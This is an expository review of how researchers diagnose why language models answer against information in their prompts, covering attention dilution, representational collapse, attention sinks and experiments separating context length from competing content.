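# Routing failure and encoding failure in language models: how experiments tell them apart

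## Where information can be lost between the prompt and the answer

Large language models sometimes give an answer that contradicts a plain statement in the prompt, even when researchers can recover the correct information from the model's activations, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers have three main explanations. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, may fail to carry the information to the position where the model produces its answer. The information may fade from the vectors before the model uses it. Or the information may arrive, but later layers override it.

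Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use a task small enough to make the disagreement concrete. The prompt sets KEY1 = [apple]. Hundreds of filler tokens follow, then KEY2 = [banana], then more filler, and finally the question "What is KEY1?" with the start of a reply, "KEY1 = [". The next token should be apple. Suppose the model produces banana. It has evidently picked up the format, since banana is a word that could fill the bracket, and it has not invented anything. It has taken the value of the wrong key. (The task is less innocent than it looks: the filler in the main experiments repeats the rival word twelve times.)

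### The path from the prompt to the output

These models are usually decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. When the model processes "apple", it therefore has no access to the question, which comes later. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer's operations in order.

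The first is a lookup in the embedding matrix, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary. The model copies the row for apple to the position where apple appears. This vector is the starting value of the position's *residual stream*, the running vector to which every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output. A layer can't delete what an earlier layer added, but it can add a vector that cancels it.

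An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the vector at each visible position into a key (a technical term, unrelated to KEY1). The scaled dot product of the two is the *attention logit* of that position. A function called the softmax then turns all the logits into weights that sum to one:

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

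where $q$ is the query, $k_j$ the key at position $j$, and $d_k$ the number of dimensions in a key. Further learned matrices turn each visible position's vector into a value vector $v_j$, and the head adds the weighted sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$ to the residual stream of the current position. The weights settle where the head reads from, and the value vectors settle what it gets there. Much of the argument about cases like apple and banana is over which of the two went wrong.

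The sum in the denominator runs over every visible position, so positions compete for attention. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tracks this competition with the *evidence mass*, $a^*$, which is the share of attention that selected heads give to the tokens stating the needed information. In an invented example, apple's position has an attention logit of 5 and a thousand filler tokens have −3 each, so apple gets 75% of the weight. Adding one rival, banana, that also scores 5 leaves apple and banana with 43% each, a larger drop in apple's share than the thousand filler tokens caused.

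After attention comes a feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP. It processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. It adds vectors to the stream in response to patterns in the vector it receives. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the *answering position* (here the open bracket at the end) by an unembedding matrix, which gives one output logit for every token in the vocabulary. Because every component only adds to the stream, apple's output logit minus banana's is a sum of separate contributions, apart from the effect of a normalisation step. For example, if the attention heads contribute +3 and the MLPs contribute −4, their sum is −1, which favours banana.

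### What the first layer holds, and what it lacks

The embedding lookup guarantees that the identity of apple is present at apple's own position at the bottom of the network, but this doesn't rule out the model losing it in a later layer. A head in layer 20 reads only the vectors that layer 19 outputs, not the original embeddings. The task also requires the fact that apple is the value of KEY1. The embedding doesn't contain this fact, because the embedding row for apple is the same whether the prompt assigns apple to KEY1, to KEY2 or to nothing.

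The network has to construct that link. Ferrando and colleagues describe one well-studied mechanism for completing a repeated pattern (A B … A, therefore B). An early head, the previous-token head, writes the identity of each token into the residual stream of the token after it. A later head, the induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier A, and copies it. This mechanism would not work if applied literally to the KEY1 prompt, because the tokens just before apple and banana and the token at the answering position are all open brackets. Only the key, a few tokens further back, distinguishes the two fruits, and if the tokenizer splits "KEY1" into "KEY" and "1", the keys differ only in one digit.

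*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes three ways a model might retrieve a bound item, such as the value apple assigned to KEY1. The model could use the position of the pair (the value in the first assignment), the name in the query (the value that goes with KEY1), or a pointer that leads directly to apple. All three depend on information that the embedding of apple does not contain.

The same holds for other kinds of derived information. A single occurrence of a word doesn't show how many times the word occurs in a list, and Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, could predict that number from the embedding layer no better than chance. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gives models the N-back task, a psychological test of whether the subject can tell if the current letter matches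 the one N places earlier. The current letter's embedding contains only the letter, with no information about a match. Similarly, the words of a constraint such as "answer in French" are embedded at their own positions, but the layers must work out what the constraint means for the reply. The dispute is therefore about whether the later layers still have derived information in a form they can use.

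### Four ways to arrive at banana

In an *encoding failure*, the information is not present in the form the task needs at any position and layer that later layers could read from. In the example, apple is never linked to KEY1, or the link is lost too early. Even perfect attention would not help, because the answering position would receive information about two fruits but nothing to show which one goes with KEY1.

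*Diffuse loss* is a gradual weakening of the information over many layers and positions. If each of 24 layers preserved 97% of some signal, a little under half would remain at the end, but the loss at any one layer would be too small to notice. Karim and colleagues formalize this idea by showing that when information passes through a chain of steps, each transmitting at most a certain fraction, the product of those fractions limits how much survives. The mathematics is sound, but the bound applies only if the information goes through every step. Attention lets the answering position read apple's position directly, across any amount of filler, so the bound does not show that distance must weaken the signal. Enough diffuse loss results in an encoding failure, but the separate name is a useful reminder that there may be no single place to fix.

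The source position is the token position where the prompt states the information or where the model first forms it. In a *routing failure*, the source position holds the information, but attention does not carry enough of it to the answering position. For example, the apple position encodes the link to KEY1, but the attention heads that should retrieve it attend to banana instead, or spread their attention over the filler.

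A *readout failure* occurs later, when the information reaches the answering position but the remaining computation does not turn it into the output. This happens, for example, when the attention heads contribute +3 toward the correct answer and the MLPs contribute −4.

Actual errors do not always fit one of these categories. On roughly half of the matches that Gong's models missed, the relevant heads attended to the right letter, but their output already pointed to the wrong answer. Gong attributes this to interference from the other letters and classifies it as a readout failure. However, the vector at the right letter's position may have already picked up its neighbours' content, which would make it partly an encoding failure. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports a clearer contrast. The correct shape disappeared from the final token's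 vector with one way of feeding in the input, but with others it stayed perfectly decodable there while the model kept answering from the wrong slot. The second pattern looks like readout failure. The first is harder to classify because either an encoding failure or a routing failure could equally well explain why a value is missing at the final token.

### Two meanings of "routing failure"

Some researchers use the word "routing" for the delivery of information by attention. In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether audio language models remember a background sound, such as rain, from the first turn of a conversation. The paper distinguishes a representation-level failure, in which the hidden states lose the sound, from a retrieval-level failure, in which attention does not route it to the output.

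Others use the word for everything between the internal state and the answer. Karim and colleagues define a *routing efficiency*,

$$\eta=\frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

in which $V$ is the correct value, $H$ the internal state at the answering position, $Y$ the model's choice among the candidate words, and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A low ratio means that the state contains the answer and the output does not reflect it. The definition has an odd consequence. If attention leaves apple stranded at its own position, $H$ contains little about apple to begin with, so the denominator shrinks along with the numerator and the ratio can stay high. The plainest case of failed delivery need not register as poor routing at all. Venkatesh's use of the term is also the wide one, for a correct count that a late MLP overwrites.

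From here on, "routing failure" has only the narrow meaning: attention does not deliver. The table translates.

| Work | Its own term | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | retrieval-level failure | routing failure |
| Karim and colleagues | readout-stage routing failure | readout failure |
| Venkatesh | routing failure | readout failure |
| Gong | precision account | routing failure |
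| Gong | interference account | readout failure |

### What each repair can reach

The labels matter because different faults need different repairs. Rearranging the prompt is the easiest repair and the least selective. When Karim and colleagues restated the correct assignment at intervals close to the question, most of the errors went away. But a fresh copy near the end gives attention a new source position, shortens the distance to the question, and makes apple the most recent fruit, so it could plausibly fix any of the four faults. Its success is useful to users but is weak evidence about the cause. Liu's advice to remove duplicates and settle contradictions before the text reaches the model is similarly unselective. Deleting the KEY2 line removes banana from the softmax denominator, but it also removes the competitor that later layers might have selected.

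Changing attention is more specific. A *softmax-level intervention* alters attention logits or weights while leaving the trained parameters fixed and not directly editing the value vectors. It can repair a routing failure but not bad content at the source, as *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows. The experiments corrupt tokens in a prompt and then impose the attention pattern from the clean version. This made results worse in three of four models, because attention went to the right positions but retrieved the wrong token identities. Restoring both the attention pattern and the embeddings recovered 45–71% of the gap in the three models with a significant effect. Gong's results suggest another limit. Sharpening the attention of the heads that perform the N-back task barely helped, whereas weakening the letter identity of the competing items improved performance in nearly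 every case. The second intervention requires knowing the right item in advance, so it can serve as a test but not as a remedy.

Retraining is the natural response to an encoding failure, because the network has to learn to form or keep the link between apple and KEY1. If the link already reaches the answering position, retraining is a poor use of effort, and the task is to find the component that overrides the link. For this reason, Venkatesh insists on diagnosing the failure first.

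### Three instruments

Researchers mostly use three tools to make the diagnosis. One is the *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity, such as the value of KEY1, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is recoverable, but as Ferrando and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses it.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the change in output. Suppose a model answers "apple" in one run and "banana" in another. If patching an attention head's output from the first run into the second changes the answer to "apple", that output has a causal effect on the answer. Later components sometimes compensate for a patch, which makes the patched component's role hard to determine.

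The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to show which token that vector favours. A switch from apple to banana in the late layers would suggest a readout failure. In some models, however, the method gives implausible tokens at intermediate depths, so the absence of apple there does not prove that the information is missing.

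## What the theories of attention dilution and representational collapse predict

Several mathematical results describe how attention affects information in long inputs, and much of the appeal of the routing and fading accounts comes from these results. They also help in designing experiments, because a probe or a patch can separate two accounts only where the accounts imply different results. Most of this theory starts from the softmax and the share of attention that the evidence can receive.

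### How much attention the evidence can keep

Suppose a head at the answering position has one evidence token to find, with attention logit $s$, among $N$ other tokens whose logits all lie $\Delta$ below it. The softmax then gives an evidence mass of

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+N e^{s-\Delta}}=\frac{1}{1+N e^{-\Delta}}$$

The level $s$ cancels, so only the lead $\Delta$ and the number of other tokens matter. With $N$ = 32,000 and a lead of 10, each of the other tokens has a tiny fraction of the evidence's weight, but together they have 1.45 times as much, so $a^*$ is about 0.41. A lead of 12 raises $a^*$ to 0.84. With a thousand other tokens, a lead of 10 gives 0.96.

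Setting $a^*$ to one half gives $\Delta=\ln N$. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives the same lead for a token to hold half of the attention. This lead is 10.4 for 32,000 tokens, and doubling the prompt adds only 0.69. A head that scores filler far below the evidence can therefore still attend to the evidence when there is a great deal of filler.

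Rivals are a different matter. If $M$ further tokens have the same logit as the evidence, the formula becomes

$$a^*=\frac{1}{1+M+N e^{-\Delta}}$$

A single rival that scores the same as the evidence caps $a^*$ at 0.5, no matter how far the evidence outscores the filler. In the example with a lead of 12, such a rival lowers $a^*$ from 0.84 to 0.46. At that lead, about 163,000 filler tokens would together receive as much weight as the one rival. A rival that scores 2 higher than the evidence caps $a^*$ at 0.12.

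The formula treats $\Delta$ as given, but Mohsin and colleagues give two reasons it might shrink with distance. First, training text contains few long-range pairs of tokens, so heads get little training in scoring distant tokens. In one large corpus, under 20% of the pairs in a 2,048-token window were more than half a window apart. Second, positional encodings, which mark each token's position, contribute less to the match between query and key as the distance grows. Moving apple from the end of a prompt to the beginning could therefore lower its share of attention even if $N$ stayed the same.

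A model can still answer correctly when the evidence mass is low. An attention weight of 10% on a large, distinctive value vector may be enough for the later layers if the other 90% falls on small vectors or on vectors that cancel each other out. None of the theories predicts the value of $a^*$ below which a real model fails.

### Why softmax attention must eventually spread out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that a trained transformer cannot keep its attention sharp on inputs of unlimited length. Their proof begins with $n$ logits that all lie between two fixed limits. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the limits, called the spread, and let $\theta$ be the temperature, a positive number that divides the logits before the softmax. Every attention weight $a_k$ then satisfies

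$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta}\le a_k\le\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

Since $\delta$ and $\theta$ are constants, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, including the weight on the evidence.

Applying this to a transformer requires showing that its logits stay within fixed limits at any input length. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, attention over the whole input, and a temperature above zero. A finite set of embeddings fits inside a bounded region. Continuous feed-forward layers map this region to another bounded region, and attention outputs a weighted average, which lies within the region its inputs span. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded at every layer, and so do the logits. For any threshold, however small, there is therefore an input length beyond which every weight in every such head is below it.

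Under the theorem, that length could be a thousand tokens or a billion. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B and 7B, two open models from Google, and measured the spread in each head. In the 2B model, the average was 5.7 and the maximum was 14.8. At this length and a temperature of 1, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention, while a head with a spread of 14.8 could give one token over 99%. So the theorem is compatible with a few heads retrieving well at 4,000 tokens even though most could not.

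They also trained a small model with a single attention head to report the class of the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Lowering the temperature whenever attention was diffuse, without changing the trained parameters, raised accuracy to 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384.

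The gain is modest for a repair aimed at dilution, perhaps because larger sets also contain values closer to the maximum. The item values were random numbers between 0 and 1, and among 1,024 such numbers the top two differ by about 0.001 on average. If the second-largest item gets the higher logit, sharpening the attention puts even more weight on the wrong item. The experiment therefore both increases length and narrows the gap between the top values, so its accuracy curve does not measure the effect of length alone.

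An appendix to the paper considers one high item among a growing number of copies of a lower item. As the weight on the high item approaches zero, the head's output becomes indistinguishable from its output without that item. This is a routing failure in the narrow sense, because the residual stream can preserve the high item at its own position but the heads no longer deliver it to other positions.

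### One strong rival among many tokens

The formula for $a^*$ gives all filler tokens the same logit. Real logits vary, and one is more likely to score high by chance when there are more tokens. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) model this effect in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. In their model, the evidence has a logit of at most $\gamma$, and the $N$ distractors have logits drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They also assume that accuracy is at most a base rate $a_0$ whenever the evidence mass falls below a threshold $\rho$.

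The proof needs only one distractor. If any distractor's logit reaches $b=\gamma+\tau\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, that distractor alone pushes the evidence mass down to $\rho$ or lower. The chance that all $N$ stay below $b$ is $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Accuracy therefore obeys

$$A_N\le a_0+(1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N$$

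For a threshold of one half, $b$ is $\gamma$. Suppose the evidence scores three standard deviations above the average distractor. The chance that no distractor scores as high is 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and close to zero with 10,000. To keep the bound from falling, the evidence logit has to grow roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

This growth is slow, and under the same assumptions ordinary dilution is usually the stricter limit. The average of $e^{Z/\tau}$ over the distractor logits $Z$ is $e^{\sigma^2/2\tau^2}$, so for large $N$ the evidence needs a logit of about $\tau\ln N+\sigma^2/2\tau$ to receive half the attention. With $\sigma=\tau=1$ and 32,000 distractors, that is 10.9, compared with 4.6 from the extreme-value formula. A single distractor that scores high by chance dominates only if the distractor logits vary widely, with $\sigma$ above roughly $4.6\tau$ at this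 length. Ghaffari and colleagues mention the growing denominator as a second route to failure, but their theorem does not include it.

They checked the normality assumption on Gemma-3-4B by hiding a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences and recording how much attention each sentence received. The scores were not normally distributed at any length. The highest standardised score was close to $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ with 20 and 100 sentences, but far above it with 50 (4.18 against 2.80). The model still gave the right code in all 30 trials, and made no errors in further tests with up to 400 sentences of generic filler.

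Accuracy did collapse when the distractors repeated the evidence sentence with a different number. It fell to 67% with one such decoy among 50 distractors and to 33% with two. Ghaffari and colleagues take this as support for counting only the *effective* distractors, those whose scores come near the evidence's. The distinction is sensible, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. If the sentences differ only in the number, the prompt doesn't show which number is correct, and guessing would give 50% with one decoy and 33% with two. The KEY1 task avoids this problem because the key identifies the right fruit.

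### What the last token's vector can hold

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) study the last token's vector in the final layer and prove a result they call *representational collapse*.

Suppose two sequences are identical except that the second repeats the last token. If all vectors are bounded and the positional signals fade to zero with distance, the last-token vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the shared text grows longer. Both sequences end in the same token, so the residual streams at their last positions start out equal. As the shared text grows, the two attention patterns over it become nearly identical, and dilution drives the weight on the extra token towards zero. The last-token vectors therefore nearly match after the first layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

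In exact arithmetic, a later layer could still magnify the tiny difference that remains, but actual models round their numbers. Many use a format called bf16, which keeps about eight significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. Once rounding has made two vectors equal, no later layer can separate them. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a question followed by a run of ones, and at around 50 digits the effect of adding another 1 approached the limit of precision. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. By the same reasoning, quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with even fewer digits to save computation, should make the collapse happen sooner.

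The theorem covers a narrow case, such as the difference between 50 ones and 51. No single token states that count, so if the last vector lacks it, there may be no intact source position to retrieve it from. This is closer to an encoding failure than a routing failure. The theorem does not directly cover two prompts that differ only in whether KEY1 is apple or cherry; the dispersion argument applies there. The positional assumption also matters. Barbero and colleagues construct two sequences of alternating logits, one starting with 1 and the other with 0, whose attention patterns stay apart at every length.

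The same paper analyses *over-squashing*, which Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes as the compression of a growing amount of information into vectors of fixed size. The usual measure is sensitivity: how much the final vector $\mathbf{y}_n$ changes after a small change to the embedding $\mathbf{v}_i$ of input token $i$. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound of the form

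$$\left\|\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}_n}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i}\right\|\le C\sum_{\text{paths } i\to n}\;\prod_{\text{layers}}\bar{\alpha}$$

A path carries information from token $i$ to the last position, either staying in place or moving forward at each layer. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ combines the attention weight for that step with the contribution of the residual stream, and $C$ is a constant. In a model with three layers and an input of five tokens, the first token has 15 paths to the last position and the last token has one, so early tokens have more chances to influence the output. Barbero and colleagues use this to explain why Gemini 1.5 reported a 0 at the start of a long run of ones more reliably than a 0 at the end. With the 0 at the end, errors began at about 300 digits.

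An upper bound can show that a token has little influence, but not that it has much. The derivation also treats the attention weights as independent of the input, so it omits the most important effect in the KEY1 task, where a token's content determines whether the head attends to it. The Gemini experiment also complicates the theory. A hint that the answer was "not necessarily a 1" improved performance considerably, so the 0 was probably still available for attention to retrieve.

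### Why models attend to the first token

If averaging over many tokens is harmful, training should teach models to do less of it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the input, often a marker that only signals the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. In a Gemma 7B head that the paper examines closely, the sink has the smallest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream when it attends to the sink. It does this until it finds the pattern it responds to.

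In Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the proportion of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average rose from 46% with 8 billion parameters to 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Small models the team trained from scratch developed almost no sinks on texts of 128 tokens and many more on longer texts. Both trends fit the idea that larger models and longer inputs need stronger limits on mixing between tokens.

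In a more direct test, the researchers compared Gemma 7B with and without its first-token marker. They changed a single word in the prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the marker was absent. But removing the marker may have impaired Gemma generally, with more mixing as only one of the symptoms. When they removed it from a small model trained with it always in first place, the validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

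Sinks make evidence mass harder to interpret. Most of the heads in an average over all heads would be idle, which is a reason to measure only selected heads. It also matters where the remaining attention goes. A sink with the same logit as apple caps apple's share at 0.5, as banana does. But the sink's value vector is small, so the head's output still points towards apple, only more weakly, whereas attention to banana adds information about the wrong fruit.

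### Why routing failure and fading overlap

Repeated soft averaging connects routing failure and diffuse loss, though they look like separate faults. Lee compares it to stirring dollops of paint, which swirl together at first and eventually become one colour. As each layer mixes the vectors at different positions, they grow more alike, which is called *over-smoothing*. The softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so every position takes in a little of everything before it. Sharper attention slows the mixing, and so does the residual stream, because it reinforces each position with its own earlier content.

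The 2024 paper by Barbero and colleagues describes an idealised case in which each layer keeps half of a position's vector and replaces the other half with attention's weighted average. After ten layers, the part that has never passed through attention is 1/1,024 of the original. Trained models lose far less information, but the example shows how diffuse attention could wear away the link between apple and KEY1 at apple's own position. The result would be diffuse loss caused by attention.

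The information can also be lost at the last token while the source stays intact, as in the example of one high item among many copies of a lower one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* makes a related distinction. In *rank collapse*, the vectors at all positions approach their common average, so the last two vectors also approach each other. But the last two vectors can be nearly equal without rank collapse, as when a token is repeated at the end and the rest of the sequence remains distinct.

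A probe that detects nothing about apple at the answering position is therefore compatible with both accounts. If a second probe, at the source position, shows that the link to KEY1 is gone, that favors representational collapse, because attention cannot deliver information that is no longer there. If the second probe detects the link, either account could still be right, because a probe may pick up information in a form that the attention heads do not transmit.

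A more informative test is to increase the attention from the answering position to the source and see whether the answer comes back. If the model then outputs apple, the source held usable information and stronger attention was enough to deliver it. If it still outputs banana, either the content at the source was unusable or the later layers overrode it. The change should affect only the answering position, because sharper attention throughout the prompt would also slow the fading. Even if the answer comes back, there is some doubt about the original fault, because the model might normally pass apple through an intermediate position and lose it there. Direct attention to the source would bypass that loss.

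### Predictions for six tests

The table lists the three accounts' predictions for the KEY1 task, with a separate row for each of the two probe positions. A dagger (†) marks cells in the same row where two accounts predict the same result.

In the test of late layers, activations taken from a run with the correct answer might add information about apple and so repair any of the faults. Activations from a prompt that mentions neither fruit are a better replacement because they remove the late layers' push towards banana without adding apple.

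The predictions for model size are the least certain. The dispersion theorem applies at every size, but a larger model may learn to give the evidence a bigger lead in attention scores. Extra layers allow more mixing, while stronger attention sinks reduce it. These theories don't predict how often late layers override a correct signal.

| Test | Routing failure | Diffuse loss | Readout failure |
|---|---|---|---|
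| Adding neutral text | Errors rise, slowly if the evidence has a large lead † | Errors rise as the information passes through more mixing † | Little change |
| Adding rivals at fixed length | Errors rise sharply † | Little change | Errors rise, since later layers have more wrong candidates to favour † |
| Probing the source position | Information present † | Information weakens from layer to layer | Information present † |
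| Probing the answering position | Information weak or absent † | Information weak or absent † | Information present |
| Raising attention logits from the answering position to the source | Correct answer returns | Little recovery † | Little recovery, unless the stronger signal outweighs the override † |
| Patching late layers with neutral activations | Little recovery † | Little recovery † | Correct answer returns |
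| Increasing model size | Errors fall if the evidence gains a larger lead † | Errors fall if sinks and sharper heads outweigh the added depth † | No clear prediction |

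## Prompt experiments: length against competing content

The simplest experiments change only the prompt and count the errors. Researchers add neutral text to test whether length itself causes errors, or keep the length fixed and replace neutral text with competing content to test whether competition does. The second test cannot distinguish a routing failure from a readout failure, because competing content would cause errors in both cases.

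### Lost in the middle

In early experiments from 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues varied the position of the relevant passage in a long input. Models answered questions less accurately when the passage was in the middle than when it was near either end. Researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle". Fading with distance alone doesn't explain it, because accuracy would then be lowest when the passage was at the start.

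Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, reproduced the pattern by training models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list began with its first items. Models that had to recall only the last few did best on the latest ones. When two GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, they recalled the ends of the list better than the middle. Disrupting the attention sinks removed the advantage of early items and impaired recall of the whole list, but did not affect recall of the last few. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the pattern is an adaptation to the demands of training, not simply a sign of lost information. Their tasks differ greatly from ordinary pre-training, so this explanation is possible but unproven for large models. It is still a good reason to hold the position of the evidence constant when comparing prompts of different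 lengths.

### Hiding the filler from attention

The best-known argument that length itself hurts performance comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (programming) and a made-up task of adding three out of 50 listed variables. Most of the experiments used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

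In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked each model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without a mistake, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. They call this perfect retrieval. The recitation shows that the words were still available at their own positions, which rules out one kind of encoding failure, but it doesn't show that attention delivered them when the model was solving the problem. A model can recite a text by repeatedly looking up the word after the last one it copied, but to solve a problem it may need to find several facts with no such cue.

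The more surprising experiment used an attention mask to stop every later token from attending to the filler. The position numbers stayed the same, so the question was still up to 30,000 positions away from the evidence. Performance fell for all eight combinations of model and task. At 30,000 hidden tokens, the drop ranged from 7.9 points (Mistral on programming) to 50 points (Llama on adding variables and on programming, where its score fell from 57.3% to 7.3%).

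This result is weaker evidence for diffuse loss than it seems, because the mask removes the causes that the theories propose. Masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator, so they can't dilute attention or compete for it. Their content can't mix into the vectors of other tokens either, and the number of layers stays the same. Only the position numbers change. Du and colleagues relate the drop to a bias that models acquire from the distribution of positions in training.

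One comparison in their results also suggests that distraction was not the cause. Llama's programming score fell by 19.4 points when the filler was visible whitespace and by 50 points when the filler was masked. If the model had failed because it attended to the filler, masking it should have made the drop smaller.

### The dispute over masking

Liu compared masked filler with the most important control, the same filler left visible. Each prompt contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth and ends with a question about the code. The statement, its position and the total length are the same in every condition, and only the surrounding text changes. The neutral filler is random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The main measure is the loss, $\Delta=\ln(p_{\text{short}}/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct code and $p_{\text{short}}$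 is its probability without filler. A loss of 0.69 nats means the probability has halved.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, visible neutral filler barely reduced performance up to 32,000 tokens. The median loss was at most 0.006 nats, and accuracy stayed between 96% and 100%. Three other models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters behaved the same way up to 4,000 tokens. When Liu masked the numeric filler instead, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 93% at 8,000 tokens, 73% at 24,000 and 52% at 32,000. Masking lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, a length at which visible filler did not lower it.

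In this task, masking caused the harm, not length. Liu attributes the harm to the long positional gap that masking creates, in which one visible token is followed by another thousands of positions later. Such gaps do not occur in training text.

Distance alone can't explain the 46-point difference between Liu's masked and visible conditions, because the question is equally far from the evidence in both. Something about the missing tokens must matter. With those tokens masked, for example, a previous-token head would find its target thousands of positions away. Distance could still damage retrieval in any long prompt. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope* (2026) analyses rotary position encoding, which many models use to mark position by rotating parts of the query and key through angles that depend on the distance between them. Over long distances, the slowly rotating parts change so little from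 one position to the next that a head cannot tell neighbouring tokens apart.

The explanation is an inference, since Liu did not train a model on text with gaps to see whether the harm disappears. The effect varies by model, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B the harm from masking was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats. The result undermines masking as a way to measure the effect of length. It is weaker evidence that length does no harm in the tasks Du and colleagues used.

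### Where length may still do harm

Even in Liu's task, one of the five models, OLMo-2-1B, is an exception. It lost 0.57 nats with only 2,048 tokens of visible neutral filler, and its accuracy fell to 91%. Liu does not explain why.

The evidence on MMLU is more mixed. Liu reproduced the masking result there, with drops of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 hidden tokens on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. A smaller test with visible filler used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4,096 added tokens:

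| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

Neutral text did less harm than the mask, as in retrieval, but whitespace did far more harm than either. Du and colleagues chose whitespace as the least distracting filler they could find, but thousands of consecutive spaces are rare in ordinary text, so they may disturb a model for much the same reason as a positional gap. Repetition alone is unlikely to be the cause, because repeating a single sentence did no harm in the retrieval task. Visible text was not tested on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so the large drops at 30,000 could still be partly due to length itself.

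The first experiment by Du and colleagues also provides evidence for a pure length effect, which Liu overlooks in describing the masked condition as the only remaining evidence. It used visible essays by the investor Paul Graham as filler, which are ordinary prose with no obvious connection to the problems. By about 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding variables had dropped 59 points from a baseline of 96%, while its recitation score had dropped by only 8 points. Even with the evidence next to the question, putting 30,000 whitespace tokens in front of both lowered accuracy by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, although the whitespace itself may have caused this drop.

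The variable task also includes competing content, because 47 of the 50 variables are wrong for any given sum. Length may do more harm when competing content is already present than when the evidence appears alone.

Long neutral text doesn't always reduce reasoning accuracy. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed whole GSM8K problems in the middle or at the end of prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. With encyclopedia and news text as filler, three of the five models scored within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at every length when the problem was in the middle. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4 points lower in the middle than at the end at 8,000 tokens, 29 points lower at 32,000 and 30 points lower at 64,000. The fifth model, GLM-4.7-FlashX, scored 14 points lower at 64,000, but that could be chance, since each condition had only 50 problems.

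Zhang and colleagues kept each problem in one piece, whereas Du and colleagues put the filler between the facts and the question. Bringing distant facts together may be harder than simply reasoning in a long text. The studies also tested different models, and the larger commercial models that Du and colleagues tested were mostly more robust. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors in adding variables with 30,000 whitespace tokens, though a Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU.

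Experiments with images also give mixed results. *Back to the Question* (2026) adds irrelevant pictures to visual questions, then replaces those pictures with black images of the same size. On three benchmarks, the replacement removed much of the harm to performance, which suggests that the pictures' content was responsible. On a fourth, about three-quarters of the harm to Qwen2.5-VL's performance remained with black images.

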